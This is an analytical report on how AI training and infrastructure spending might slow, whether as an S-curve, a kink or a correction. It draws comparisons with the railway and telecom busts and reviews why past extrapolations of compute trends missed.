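Analysts also disagree about whether a slowdown now would make a later crash less likely. A Wall Street veteran quoted in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) calls the current constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". On this view, companies that build less in 2027 will have less unused capacity in 2028. According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation*, however, the large companies' strong finances protect the boom from the defaults that ended earlier ones but could also let them overinvest for years after returns have become inadequate.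 Spending would then fall later and from a higher peak.

### Railways after 1847 and telecoms after 2000

British railway companies increased construction spending from a few million pounds a year in the early 1840s to about £44 million in 1847, or around 7% of national income. Railway share prices had peaked two years earlier, in the summer of 1845, and by 1850 they had fallen by about two thirds.

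Railway construction continued to grow after share prices fell, because investors had bought their shares in instalments. They paid a small deposit and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it. These obligations kept money coming in, much as signed leases would today. A financial crisis in 1847 then made it harder for investors to pay. By the early 1850s, railway spending had fallen by roughly three quarters, and it stayed well below its peak for the rest of the decade.

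The companies never built about a third of the mileage Parliament had authorised, but Britain's network still grew from about 2,400 miles at the end of 1845 to about 6,000 five years later. Many of the new lines carried trains for more than a century.

In the telecom bust, American telecom companies' capital spending fell faster, from a peak of a little under $120 billion in 2000 to roughly half that by 2003. Two decades later it had still not returned to its peak, even without adjusting for inflation.

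Suppliers' credit helped spread the losses. The equipment maker Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecom company that bought its products. When Lucent refused to make a further payment in 2001, Winstar went bankrupt, and Lucent lost both a customer and much of the money it had lent. Broadcom guarantees other lenders' money instead of lending its own, but if its customer failed, it too would lose the business, and it would owe money at the same time.

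Most of the fibre-optic cable the telecom companies had laid carried no traffic at first. New owners bought networks for a small fraction of their cost. Global Crossing, for example, listed assets of more than $20 billion when it went bankrupt in 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought over 60% of the business for $250 million. Internet traffic eventually filled much of the cable. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, said that investors were right about the internet's potential, "but many still lost lots of money" (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*).

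These two cases are famous because they were severe, so they probably overstate the usual fall. The Star's *What if the AI boom reverses?* (2026) reports that technology investment fell after every technology boom since the Second World War, including by 5% after the booms of the 1960s and by 18.6% over two years after 2000. The 18.6% fall is much smaller than the fall in telecoms because it covers all technology. Like telecom investment, AI capex is concentrated in one part of the technology industry, so the telecom figure may be the better guide to a bad outcome.

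The AI buildout is large even compared with these booms. A Brookings paper estimates that spending on American AI infrastructure will average 3.63% of GDP a year through 2032, according to *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (EconoTimes, 2026). A chart in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) puts AI ahead of America's canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecoms. Britain's railways took a higher share of GDP from 1846 to 1848, but the AI figure is an eight-year average and depends largely on spending that has not happened yet.

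AI chips also lose value much faster than track or cable. At a sponsored panel published by The Information, Charles Fisher of the cloud company Lambda said that lenders notice this difference, because cable networks last for decades while AI chips are usually estimated to last six years. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, new chips after six years offer 7.5 times as much computing per dollar. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave replied that much older Nvidia chips still earn strong returns, but CoreWeave rents out such chips and was doing so during a shortage. The closest equivalents to unused fibre are the buildings and power connections, which a new owner could use for better chips years later.

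### Moving compute out of training

Training could fall faster than capex because developers can move chips from training models to serving customers within weeks or months, while a data centre owner may need a year or more to run down its construction projects. Serving customers brings in money at once, whereas a training run pays off only after the developer releases the model.

A modest cut in total compute spending can cause a proportionally larger cut in training spending. A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, with $3 billion for serving customers and $7 billion for R&D. A tenth of the R&D spending, or $0.7 billion, goes to final training runs. These proportions are close to Anthropic's split between customers and R&D in early 2026 and OpenAI's share for final runs in 2024. Investors then force the developer to cut the total to $8 billion, a fifth less. If serving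 customers still takes $3 billion, R&D falls to $5 billion, or by 29%. If customer use has grown and serving it takes $4 billion, R&D falls to $4 billion, or by 43%. In that case, if final runs still get a tenth of R&D spending, their budget falls from $0.7 billion to $0.4 billion.

Because final runs take a small part of the total, the developer could keep the full $0.7 billion for its largest run and cut experiments from $6.3 billion to $3.3 billion. That would work for one run, but the developer would know less about how to design the next one. It would also have to persuade investors who wanted profits soon to wait for a new model.

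The effect on training also depends on what caused the correction. If lenders withdraw while customers still want more than the developer can supply, the developer would probably use its chips to serve paying customers before training. If customers leave, the developer has idle chips. Under a long lease it must pay for those chips whether it uses them or not, so it could train a larger model for little extra money until it renegotiated the lease, rented the chips to someone else or defaulted.

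A fall in training budgets would also be hard to see in lists of the largest training runs. When developers train smaller models, the largest earlier run remains the record, so the frontier appears flat even though budgets have fallen.

### Cheaper compute after a bust

A correction would also make each dollar of the remaining budget go further. If owners have built more data centres than customers want, they compete on rent. The change in the compute a developer can rent is:

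change in compute = change in budget ÷ change in price

If the budget and the rent both halve, the developer can still do a training run of the same size. If the budget halves and the rent falls by 30%, the run shrinks by about 29% (0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.71). Rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, and reversing that increase would offset a 23% budget cut.

Rents could fall a long way in a severe glut. An owner that wants to recover the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre over five years must charge at least $8.5 billion a year, which includes $0.9 billion for running costs but no interest or profit. Once the site is built, any rent above $0.9 billion a year is better than leaving it idle, so owners would have a reason to keep renting out machines until rents had fallen by almost 90%. Rents would probably not fall that far, because cheap compute would attract new uses.

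New chips could also become cheaper if chip designers gave up most of their profit. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* thought this might happen by 2030 and would cut the cost of a data centre once, by 30–60%, depending on the share spent on chips. A collapse in orders could make this happen sooner.

Many of today's leading developers would be slow to benefit from lower compute prices, because a company with a five-year fixed-price lease keeps paying the boom price after the market rate falls. Anthropic has signed far more of these contracts than it can pay for from current revenue. Developers with cash and few commitments would gain most, along with anyone who bought data centres from bankrupt owners, as buyers did with fibre networks after 2001. A different company might therefore carry out the largest training run after a correction.

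Nesov expects a crash in the early 2030s, then a recovery from a lower level. If the cost of the largest training system halved from $140 billion in 2028 to $70 billion by 2032, it would have to grow about 1.15x a year for the next 18 years to reach Nesov's rough figure of $840 billion in 2050.

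## When compute growth reaches the residual rate under each shape

The S-curve, the kink and the correction are easiest to compare with the same starting budget and the same ceiling. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody knows where the ceiling is and the size of the correction is an assumption.

Training budgets start at $500 million, which is 5% of a $10 billion ceiling. They initially grow 3.5x a year, and price-performance improves 1.4x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute for a current frontier run at about $500 million and cites projections of $1–10 billion for the next generation of models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses almost the same growth rates, 1.4x a year for hardware improvement and 3.57x for investment. The 3.57x comes from dividing compute growth of 5x by 1.4, so it is not an independent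 check on the 3.5x.

On the S-curve, budgets follow the logistic formula. With the kink, they grow 3.5x a year until they reach $10 billion. In the correction, they grow at the full rate for two years, halve in the third, and then recover at 25% a year until they reach the ceiling.

| Year | S-curve: budget | S-curve: compute growth | Kink: budget | Kink: compute growth | Correction: budget | Correction: compute growth |
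|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.50 billion | | $0.50 billion | | $0.50 billion | |
| 1 | $1.56 billion | 4.4x | $1.75 billion | 4.9x | $1.75 billion | 4.9x |
| 2 | $3.92 billion | 3.5x | $6.13 billion | 4.9x | $6.13 billion | 4.9x |
| 3 | $6.93 billion | 2.5x | $10 billion | 2.3x | $3.06 billion | 0.7x |
| 4 | $8.88 billion | 1.8x | $10 billion | 1.4x | $3.83 billion | 1.75x |
| 5 | $9.65 billion | 1.5x | $10 billion | 1.4x | $4.79 billion | 1.75x |
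| 6 | $9.90 billion | 1.4x | $10 billion | 1.4x | $5.98 billion | 1.75x |

Each year's compute growth is the budget's growth multiplied by 1.4. In year 3 of the kink, for example, the budget grows 1.63x, from $6.13 billion to $10 billion, so compute grows 2.3x (1.63 × 1.4). In year 1 of the S-curve, the budget grows 3.11x, so compute grows 4.4x (3.11 × 1.4).

### Different growth rates, the same total

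Compute grows fast for longer under the kink than under the S-curve, but its growth falls to the residual rate about two years earlier. The first full year at 1.4x is year 4 under the kink, while growth under the S-curve doesn't round to 1.4x until year 6. If year 0 is 2026, those years are 2030 and 2032.

By year 6, however, training runs are almost the same size on both paths, at 149 times the starting compute on the S-curve and 151 times with the kink. Budgets have risen about twentyfold on both paths, and price-performance has improved equally on each. The gap is widest after 2.4 years, when the kink's budget reaches the ceiling. The S-curve's budget has just passed half the ceiling by then, so its runs are about half as large as the kink's. The S-curve's runs take another ten months to reach the size the kink's runs had at 2.4 years.

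The next table gives the number of years until a frontier run uses 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 times the compute of the year-0 run.

| Compute compared with year 0 | S-curve | Kink | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.6 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 30x | 2.7 years | 2.1 years | 4.0 years |
| 100x | 4.9 years | 4.8 years | 6.2 years |
| 1,000x | 11.6 years | 11.6 years | 11.6 years |

The difference between an S-curve and a kink therefore hardly matters for forecasting when training compute will have grown a hundredfold, but it matters much more for forecasting the size of next year's run.

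Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Edelman and Ho, estimates a much longer delay from a gradual slowdown, about five years for a trillion-dollar cluster. It compares slowing growth with growth that continues at its old rate, so the gap keeps widening. In this report, both paths stop at the same ceiling, and the slower one catches up.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did a similar calculation using one company's plans instead of an assumed ceiling. They converted OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030 into FLOP, assuming that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028, then slows. This slowdown looks more like a kink than an S-curve, but growth does not fall to the residual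 rate. They assume that compute growth after 2030 stays at its 2029–2030 rate, which would equal the residual rate only if OpenAI planned no increase in spending from 2029 to 2030.

### What a halving of budgets costs

Annual compute growth falls below 1.4x sooner in the correction than with the kink. When the budget halves, a run gets 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 times as much compute as the year before. During the recovery, compute grows 1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75x a year, which is faster than on either of the other paths from year 5. The budget reaches the ceiling in year 9, and growth settles at 1.4x from year 10. An analyst who took the drop in year 3 as the arrival of the residual rate would be several years too early.

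The loss from a halving can also be expressed in time. At the residual rate, the number of years that compute needs to double is:

ln(2) ÷ ln(1.4) = 0.693 ÷ 0.336 = 2.06 years

Halving the budget sets compute back by about two years of growth at 1.4x a year, whatever the budget was before, and cutting it to a quarter would set compute back by about four years.

The largest run before the fall, in year 2, uses 24 times the starting compute. The largest run in year 3 uses 17 times, and the largest in year 4 uses 29 times. If growth is smooth within each year, developers pass the old record about 20 months after setting it. If budgets did not recover at all, cheaper hardware alone would let them pass it after a little more than two years. A glut of data centres could shorten the wait by lowering rents.

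The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply reduce their investment if it fails to generate revenue, but doesn't estimate by how much. The telecom bust gives some idea of the possible size and speed. Verizon reported that telecom capital spending would be about $45 billion in 2003, down from $118 billion in 2000. It was urging American regulators to encourage investment, so it had an interest in making the decline look severe, and other data show a smaller drop, of roughly half.

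Taken at face value, Verizon's figures show a fall of 62% over three years, or 27% a year, which is deeper but more gradual than the halving in the example. A training budget that shrank by 27% a year would buy about the same amount of computing every year, because 0.73 × 1.4 is 1.02. Frontier runs would stay roughly the same size for three years instead of shrinking and recovering, but the developer would still lose 2.9 years of growth at the residual rate.

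A recovery at 25% a year is probably optimistic if telecoms are the right comparison. Compound Semiconductor's *RHK Sees Rebound In North American Service Provider Capital Expenditures In 2003* reports a forecast by the research firm RHK, which put North American telecom spending at about $53 billion in 2002, 20% below 2001. RHK expected growth to resume the next year because the companies had better cash flow and stronger balance sheets. Two decades later, American telecom spending had not regained its peak. If training budgets in the example stayed at $3.06 billion after the fall, compute would grow 1.4x a year from year 4, as with the kink. But it would remain about three and a half years behind the kink's path and reach 1,000 times the starting level only after about 15 years.

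### The same paths for installed compute

Installed compute responds more slowly to all three shapes. The table below gives its yearly growth under the earlier model, in which chips last five years. These figures hold if spending on chips follows the same path as the training budgets above and had already followed the relevant growth path for years.

| Year | S-curve | Kink | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
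| 1 | 4.44x | 4.90x | 4.90x |
| 2 | 3.73x | 4.90x | 4.90x |
| 3 | 2.81x | 2.82x | 1.56x |
| 4 | 2.15x | 1.90x | 1.62x |
| 5 | 1.81x | 1.66x | 1.66x |
| 6 | 1.63x | 1.54x | 1.67x |
| 7 | 1.52x | 1.45x | 1.63x |
| 8 | 1.45x | 1.40x | 1.75x |

The S-curve and the kink are now harder to tell apart. Installed compute grows 2.8x in year 3 under both. Growth falls to 1.45x in year 7 under the kink and in year 8 under the S-curve, so the gap between them shrinks from about two years to one.

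The correction looks even milder. Installed compute grows 1.56x in the year that spending on chips halves from its peak, and growth stays above the residual rate throughout. Owners buy 24 units of computing in year 2 and have about 30 in service at the end of it. In year 3 they buy 16.8 more and retire almost nothing, because they bought very few chips in the years when the oldest ones were new. Even if they bought no chips in year 3, their installed compute would hardly fall.

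These figures apply to a developer whose purchases have grown 3.5x a year. Hyperscalers' capex has grown more slowly, at 1.7x a year. If spending that had grown at that rate halved, installed compute would grow 1.39x in the year of the fall. Someone who tracked only the total stock of chips could therefore mistake a halving of worldwide capex for an ordinary year of growth at the residual rate.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, describes a gradual slowdown in the growth of installed compute. It projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to around 370 GW by 2031. Annual growth falls from 3.4x in the past to about 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031.

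The 1.25x figure measures growth in electrical power, and compute grows faster than power because newer chips do more calculation per watt. If compute per watt improves 1.33x a year, as it did at OpenAI, power growth of 2.2x and 1.25x a year would mean compute growth of about 2.9x and 1.7x. Compute would therefore still be growing faster than the residual rate of 1.4x a year in 2031. In the S-curve example, growth in installed compute falls from 2.8x to 1.6x in three years. A similar decline takes about five years in the Europe 2031 forecast, which is reasonable for a world total that has been growing more slowly than the leading developers' compute.

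The main cause of slowing in that forecast is also physical: the limited supply of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The forecasters assume that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031, enough in theory to produce chips for 780–870 GW of AI data centres from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity went to AI, the limit would be 390–430 GW, only a little above the forecast. More investment would do little to raise that limit until suppliers had built more machines.

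### How far the ceiling and the shape move the date

With a kink, a ceiling ten times as high delays the slowdown by only 1.8 years. On an S-curve, growth approaches the residual rate of 1.4x but never reaches it. To compare the effect of the shape with that of the ceiling, we therefore count the residual rate as reached once compute per run has grown by no more than 1.45x over the previous 12 months. The table gives the time until this happens.

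| Ceiling on the training budget | Kink | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3.4 years | 5.7 years |
| $20 billion | 3.9 years | 6.3 years |
| $100 billion | 5.2 years | 7.6 years |

Compute growth falls to 1.45x about 2.4 years later with an S-curve than with a kink, a longer delay than a tenfold increase in the ceiling causes. With a kink, the ceiling would have to be almost $200 billion for growth to reach that rate on the same date as with an S-curve and a $10 billion ceiling. The size of the effect depends somewhat on the threshold. If the threshold is 1.5x instead, the shape moves the date by 1.8 years, the same as a tenfold change in the ceiling.

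Both effects depend on how fast spending grows. If it grew 1.7x a year, a tenfold higher ceiling would delay the date by 4.3 years, and the change of shape would delay it by about 4.5 years.

A tenfold difference in the ceiling is also large in practice. GPT-4's training budget was about a twentieth of the cost of the machines it ran on. At that ratio, a $10 billion run would need a $200 billion training system, and a $100 billion run would need a $2 trillion system, about twice this year's AI capex worldwide. Longer runs use up more of a machine's value, so the systems could be somewhat cheaper. But *Slowdown After 2028* judged even a $770 billion system probably out of reach without a major advance in AI. Forecasters are more likely to disagree about the ceiling by a factor of two or three, which would shift the date by only seven to eleven months.

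The ceiling matters far more for the amount of compute. With a kink, a frontier run would use 1,000 times the starting compute after 4.8 years under a $100 billion ceiling, and after 11.6 years under a $10 billion ceiling. So two forecasters could agree closely on when growth will slow and still disagree tenfold about the size of training runs afterwards.

A correction is harder to place on the same scale because it has two relevant dates. Growth first falls below 1.4x in year 3, but doesn't settle there until year 10. The second date depends mainly on how fast investors return. If the budget recovered at 50% a year, it would reach the ceiling again after six years instead of 8.3.

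### If hardware improves faster or slower

The rate of improvement in price-performance determines how fast compute grows once budgets stop growing, and how much compute developers gain afterwards. It does not affect the date at which budgets stop growing. In its work on the length of training runs, Epoch AI used an estimate of 1.35x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.25x to 1.47x. Its more recent estimate of 1.49x is just above that interval. The table uses the kink with a $10 billion ceiling, except for the third column, which applies to any budget.

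| Price-performance growth a year | Compute growth after budgets stop | Growth lost when a budget halves | Time to 100x compute | Time to 1,000x compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.3x | 2.6 years | 6.1 years | 14.9 years |
| 1.4x | 1.4x | 2.1 years | 4.8 years | 11.6 years |
| 1.5x | 1.5x | 1.7 years | 4.0 years | 9.6 years |

Whether the residual rate is 1.3x or 1.5x changes the date of the 1,000-fold increase by more than five years and the date of the hundredfold increase by about two. Whether spending follows an S-curve or a kink makes no visible difference to the date of the 1,000-fold increase. If the residual rate is 1.5x, compute growth will never fall to 1.4x unless budgets shrink.

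An exchange in the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028* gives reason to consider the lower end. A participant combined separate trends to forecast growth of about 1.4x a year through 2045, assuming that nobody develops artificial general intelligence before then. Computing power per square millimetre of chip would grow 1.25x a year. The area of chip that a dollar buys would grow about 1.1x a year, as manufacturing became 5% cheaper each year and Nvidia gradually gave up its profit margin, a one-time gain of 4x. A reply put that margin at only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, so eliminating it would provide just a third more computing per dollar. Spread over 20 years, this smaller gain lowers the participant's forecast to about 1.33x a year.

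Better use of the chips could instead raise the rate. Epoch AI found that the fraction of peak speed that training runs achieve rose by about 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x, though it had data for only 22 models. If that continued after budgets went flat, compute, measured as calculations performed, would grow 1.4 × 1.1 = 1.54x a year. This could not continue for long, because a developer that already achieved 40% of peak speed would reach 100% within ten years, and training runs always lose some time to communication between chips and to breakdowns.

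Because hardware improves unevenly, the effect of a correction also depends on its timing. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of newly bought chips rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025. If budgets halved in a year like 2025, compute per run would fall by less than 5%, compared with almost 40% in a year like 2024.

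## Why extended trends miss the shape

The simplest way to forecast training spending is to measure how fast it has grown and assume that it will keep growing at that rate. If spending follows an S-curve, this can work well for years, because the early part of a logistic curve is almost an exponential. The two paths are related by:

spending on the S-curve = early exponential × (1 − share of the ceiling reached)

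The early exponential is the path spending would take if it kept its initial growth rate forever. When spending reaches 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below that path, and at half the ceiling it is still only a factor of two below.

Cost estimates for training runs are too rough to reveal gaps of this size, since Cottier and colleagues consider each estimate accurate only to within a factor of three or four. If spending follows an S-curve, its early exponential trend doesn't overestimate it by a factor of three until spending reaches two thirds of its ceiling. By then, growth has slowed from 3.5x to 1.5x a year.

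An average of several estimates is more precise than any one of them. If each estimate is accurate to within a factor of three and their errors are independent, an analyst needs only three estimates to detect a factor-of-two gap, but about 110 to detect a gap of 10%. Cottier and colleagues had 45 models spread over eight years, and the errors in their estimates aren't independent, because many of the estimates used the same assumptions about chip prices and depreciation.

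The early growth rate is uncertain too. Cottier and colleagues' 95% interval runs from 2.0x to 3.1x a year. After two years, spending would be 2.4 times as high at the top rate as at the bottom rate. That gap is larger than the one between an S-curve at its midpoint and its early exponential extended to the same date.

The table returns to the example of a training budget that starts at $200 million and at first grows about 3.5x a year.

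| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | $0.70 billion | $2.5 billion | $8.6 billion | $30 billion |
| Kink at $10 billion | $0.70 billion | $2.5 billion | $8.6 billion | $10 billion |
| S-curve with a $100 billion ceiling | $0.70 billion | $2.4 billion | $7.9 billion | $23 billion |
| S-curve with a $10 billion ceiling | $0.67 billion | $2.0 billion | $4.7 billion | $7.5 billion |

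In year 2, the budgets on the two S-curves differ by only 20%, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. Up to that point, even the lower S-curve looks much like steady growth, with budgets within about 5% of a path that grows 3.16x every year. Extending that path would give a forecast of $6.3 billion for year 3, 36% above the curve's budget, and $20 billion for year 4, 2.7 times the curve's budget.

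Forecasters can tell a kink from an S-curve only during the short period when the two shapes differ enough. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two are equally likely, both with a $10 billion ceiling, and then sees one cost estimate, accurate to a factor of three, that falls exactly on the kink's path. The probability of a kink should rise from 50% to only 51% if the estimate is for year 2, and to 60% if it is for year 3. If the estimate is for year 4, the probability should rise to only 52%, because both budgets are by then close to the ceiling.

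Past spending shows no sign of a kink or a correction before it happens, though bond prices or a developer's accounts might give some warning. Afterwards, a kink is easier to recognise than an S-curve. Once spending stops growing, the ratio of the old trend to actual spending grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, so after about a year the gap is larger than the error of a single cost estimate. On an S-curve, spending takes 2.3 to 2.6 years to go from 10% below its early exponential trend to a third or a quarter of that trend.

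### Fitting an S-curve to early data

An analyst who suspects an S-curve can fit one to the data and read off the ceiling. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, tested this method by fitting about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the truth, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, repeats the rule but gives the confidence as 95%. The 90% figure is probably safer, since it comes from the study itself.

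Training budgets fall far short of the accuracy condition. The coverage condition is also awkward for forecasters, because the slowdown is well under way by the time spending reaches half the ceiling.

The figures for hyperscalers' capex are accurate enough, but fitting a logistic curve to them gives no useful estimate of a ceiling, because the growth rate rose from 2023 to 2026 and a logistic curve's growth rate always falls.

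*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) simulates populations that grow logistically. Data from the early and middle part of the curve were enough to estimate the growth rate and the starting size. When the ceiling was one of the unknowns, the same data left an extremely wide range of possible values for it. A ceiling has almost no effect on growth while the population is far below it, so early data contain almost no information about it.

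Collecting more early data does little to locate the ceiling. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (Cook, 2025) found that a fit to points from before the midpoint may fail completely or have very wide errors, and that a few points spread along the curve are better than many at one end. By this reasoning, two or three good cost estimates from 2028 would help more than a more complete list of training runs from 2020 to 2024.

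When a fit fails, the analyst at least knows something is wrong. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) describes a worse outcome for a more flexible method, one that fits any curve that rises and levels off. If the data end while the curve is still rising, the method estimates a plateau with a narrow margin of error, and the result is "wrong without any sign of trouble in the fit itself".

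Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis, who had fitted at least 15,000 logistic curves to real data, reports that every fitting program flattens the curve as early as the data allow, and that noisy data make this worse. To compensate, Modis fits each curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling. Even with this correction, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

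A ceiling can also rise after the forecast. In 2007 Modis thought that Microsoft's revenue might be about halfway to its limit. By 2025 its revenue was roughly three and a half times the 2007 level, after inflation. Modis had made the forecast conditional on Microsoft not changing in any major way, and the company has since built a huge cloud business. AI developers could also raise their own ceiling by finding new sources of revenue that can't be predicted from past spending.

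### Few runs, and late estimates

The growth rate an analyst extends depends on which models the sample includes and when it starts. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the growth of training compute in several ways. It classed models as "notable" if they were highly cited, set a record, had historical importance or were widely used.

| Models | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
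| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Ten largest at any time | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

Over three years, growth of 4.1x a year multiplies compute by 69, and growth of 9.5x a year multiplies it by 857. The 9.5x rate is a poor guide to the future because language models started small and grew quickly until they caught up with the largest models of other kinds, around 2020. An analyst in 2020 had only three years of data on language models and could have mistaken this catch-up for a lasting trend.

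The most recent data matter most for spotting a slowdown, but they are also the least precise. With 27 months of new models, Epoch AI could only estimate that training compute had grown between 1.5x and 11.8x a year since February 2022. That range is consistent with compute growth having fallen almost to the residual rate or having more than doubled.

Public data have become scarcer since then. If compute had kept growing 5x a year after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest run by November 2026 would have used over 4×10²⁷ FLOP, more than eight times as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI has no estimate that high, but missing data could explain this as easily as slower growth could.

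Estimates of training costs are also published late. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in March 2023, and Cottier and colleagues published their estimate of its cost in 2024. In two years, budgets that grow 3.5x a year grow twelvefold, and a kink could be long past before anyone published an estimate for a model trained after it. Analysts may then revise the early figures. When Modis updated a curve of American AIDS cases after ten years, some of the old data had changed by as much as 80%.

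### The break around 2018

The growth of frontier compute has slowed at least once before. Epoch AI compared a constant growth rate with one that changes at some date, using the ten largest models at any time. It repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamplings of the data, and the changing rate was the better choice in every one.

The size and date of the break are much less certain. They depend partly on AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two programs that play the board game Go. Google DeepMind trained them with far more compute than other models of their time, and used most of it to simulate games.

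| How Epoch AI modelled the break | Growth a year afterwards | Range of dates for the break |
|---|---|---|
| Without the two Go programs | 4.2x | October 2016 to August 2019 |
| With the two Go programs | 3.3x | December 2016 to January 2018 |
| Without them, but allowing compute to jump at the break | 4.8x | September 2014 to June 2020 |

Epoch AI prefers the first version but isn't confident in it, and can't say what caused the slowdown. One possibility is that researchers had been running small experiments on a fraction of the hardware they could afford. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they scaled up very quickly, until runs passed about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. On this account, growth slowed because developers had used up this slack, not because budgets had reached a ceiling. A developer that raises the share of its compute going to training would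 use up its slack in a similar way.

Two data points were enough to change the estimated growth rate after the break from 4.2x to 3.3x, even with six years of hindsight. An analyst looking for a break in 2026 has less hindsight and less complete data.

### Trends extended too far

OpenAI published *AI and compute* in May 2018, close to the most likely date of the break. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. The largest model in its data was AlphaGo Zero, one of the two models that Epoch AI later excluded as outliers.

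OpenAI assumed no particular shape for the end of the trend. It expected cost to limit growth eventually, but argued that growth could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. It also warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. But Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years.

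The trend did not last that long. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the trend implied that the largest model would use 20,000 petaFLOPS-days of compute, according to *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022). (A petaFLOPS-day is about 8.6×10¹⁹ FLOP.) GPT-3 used about 3,600, less than a fifth as much. Some time later, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* calculated that a model on the trend would need about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2–1.5 billion. OpenAI's next record, GPT-4, used only 67 times GPT-3's compute. By the time it came out in 2023, the trend had risen to about 80 times GPT-4's compute.

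In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long anyone could afford this growth. Compute was growing tenfold a year while hardware became ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that the largest experiment then cost about $10 million and that a technology company would spend at most $20 billion, a limit the trend would reach in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend $200 billion could keep up for 5 to 6 years, and a thousandfold improvement in specialised hardware might extend this to about ten.

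Carey presented these figures as upper limits and said the trend might end earlier, suddenly or gradually. The limits were correct, but the 3.4-month trend ended years before anyone came near the most they could afford. Around the time private money would have run out had the trend continued, GPT-4 cost about $40 million, one five-hundredth of Carey's ceiling. A spending ceiling gives the latest date at which a trend can end, but growth may slow much earlier for other reasons.

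In 2024, Cottier and colleagues made a more modest extrapolation. They assumed that GPT-4's training cost of $40 million would grow 2.4x a year, and concluded that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, the most expensive run would have cost about $740 million by July 2026, but the highest public estimate by then was about $400 million. The forecast may still prove right, because the deadline hasn't passed and the 1.8x gap is within the error of a single estimate.

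They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024. No public cost estimate for a 2024 run is near that figure. But Amodei may have been counting the full price of the machines, and by that measure even GPT-4 cost $800 million.

### Slowdowns called too early

Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, predicted in January 2022 that OpenAI's trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already. They calculated that a model on the trend would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if cheaper hardware doubled computing per dollar every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027.

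They also estimated that if the trend continued, by the end of 2025 a single training run would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. They expected growth to slow gradually instead of stopping abruptly.

They were right that growth of about 10x a year could not last, but too early in concluding that future progress would depend much more on better algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute. Growth had dropped to between 4x and 5x a year and stayed there. By July 2025 the largest known run had about 1,700 times GPT-3's compute. None of the usual shapes describes this well, because growth fell from one fast rate to another, and the slower rate still required developers to spend far more each year.

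Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, also from 2022, repeated Carey's calculation with compute doubling every six months. It considered three scenarios, in which the fast trend lasted another 8, 12 or 18 years, and gave the 8-year scenario a weight of 75%. Growth would then return gradually to the pace of Moore's law, with compute doubling roughly every 20 months. It projected that the largest model in 2025 would use about 8×10²⁵ FLOP, with a 95% range of 2×10²⁵ to 1.4×10²⁶.

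Grok 4 used 5×10²⁶ FLOP, over six times the central figure and more than three times the top of the range. The gradual slowdown in the projection explains little of the error, since it had barely begun by 2025. Epoch AI had described its results as projections of past trends, not its best guess about the future. Still, the range was far too narrow, and the projection was too low, unlike OpenAI's trend, which was too high.

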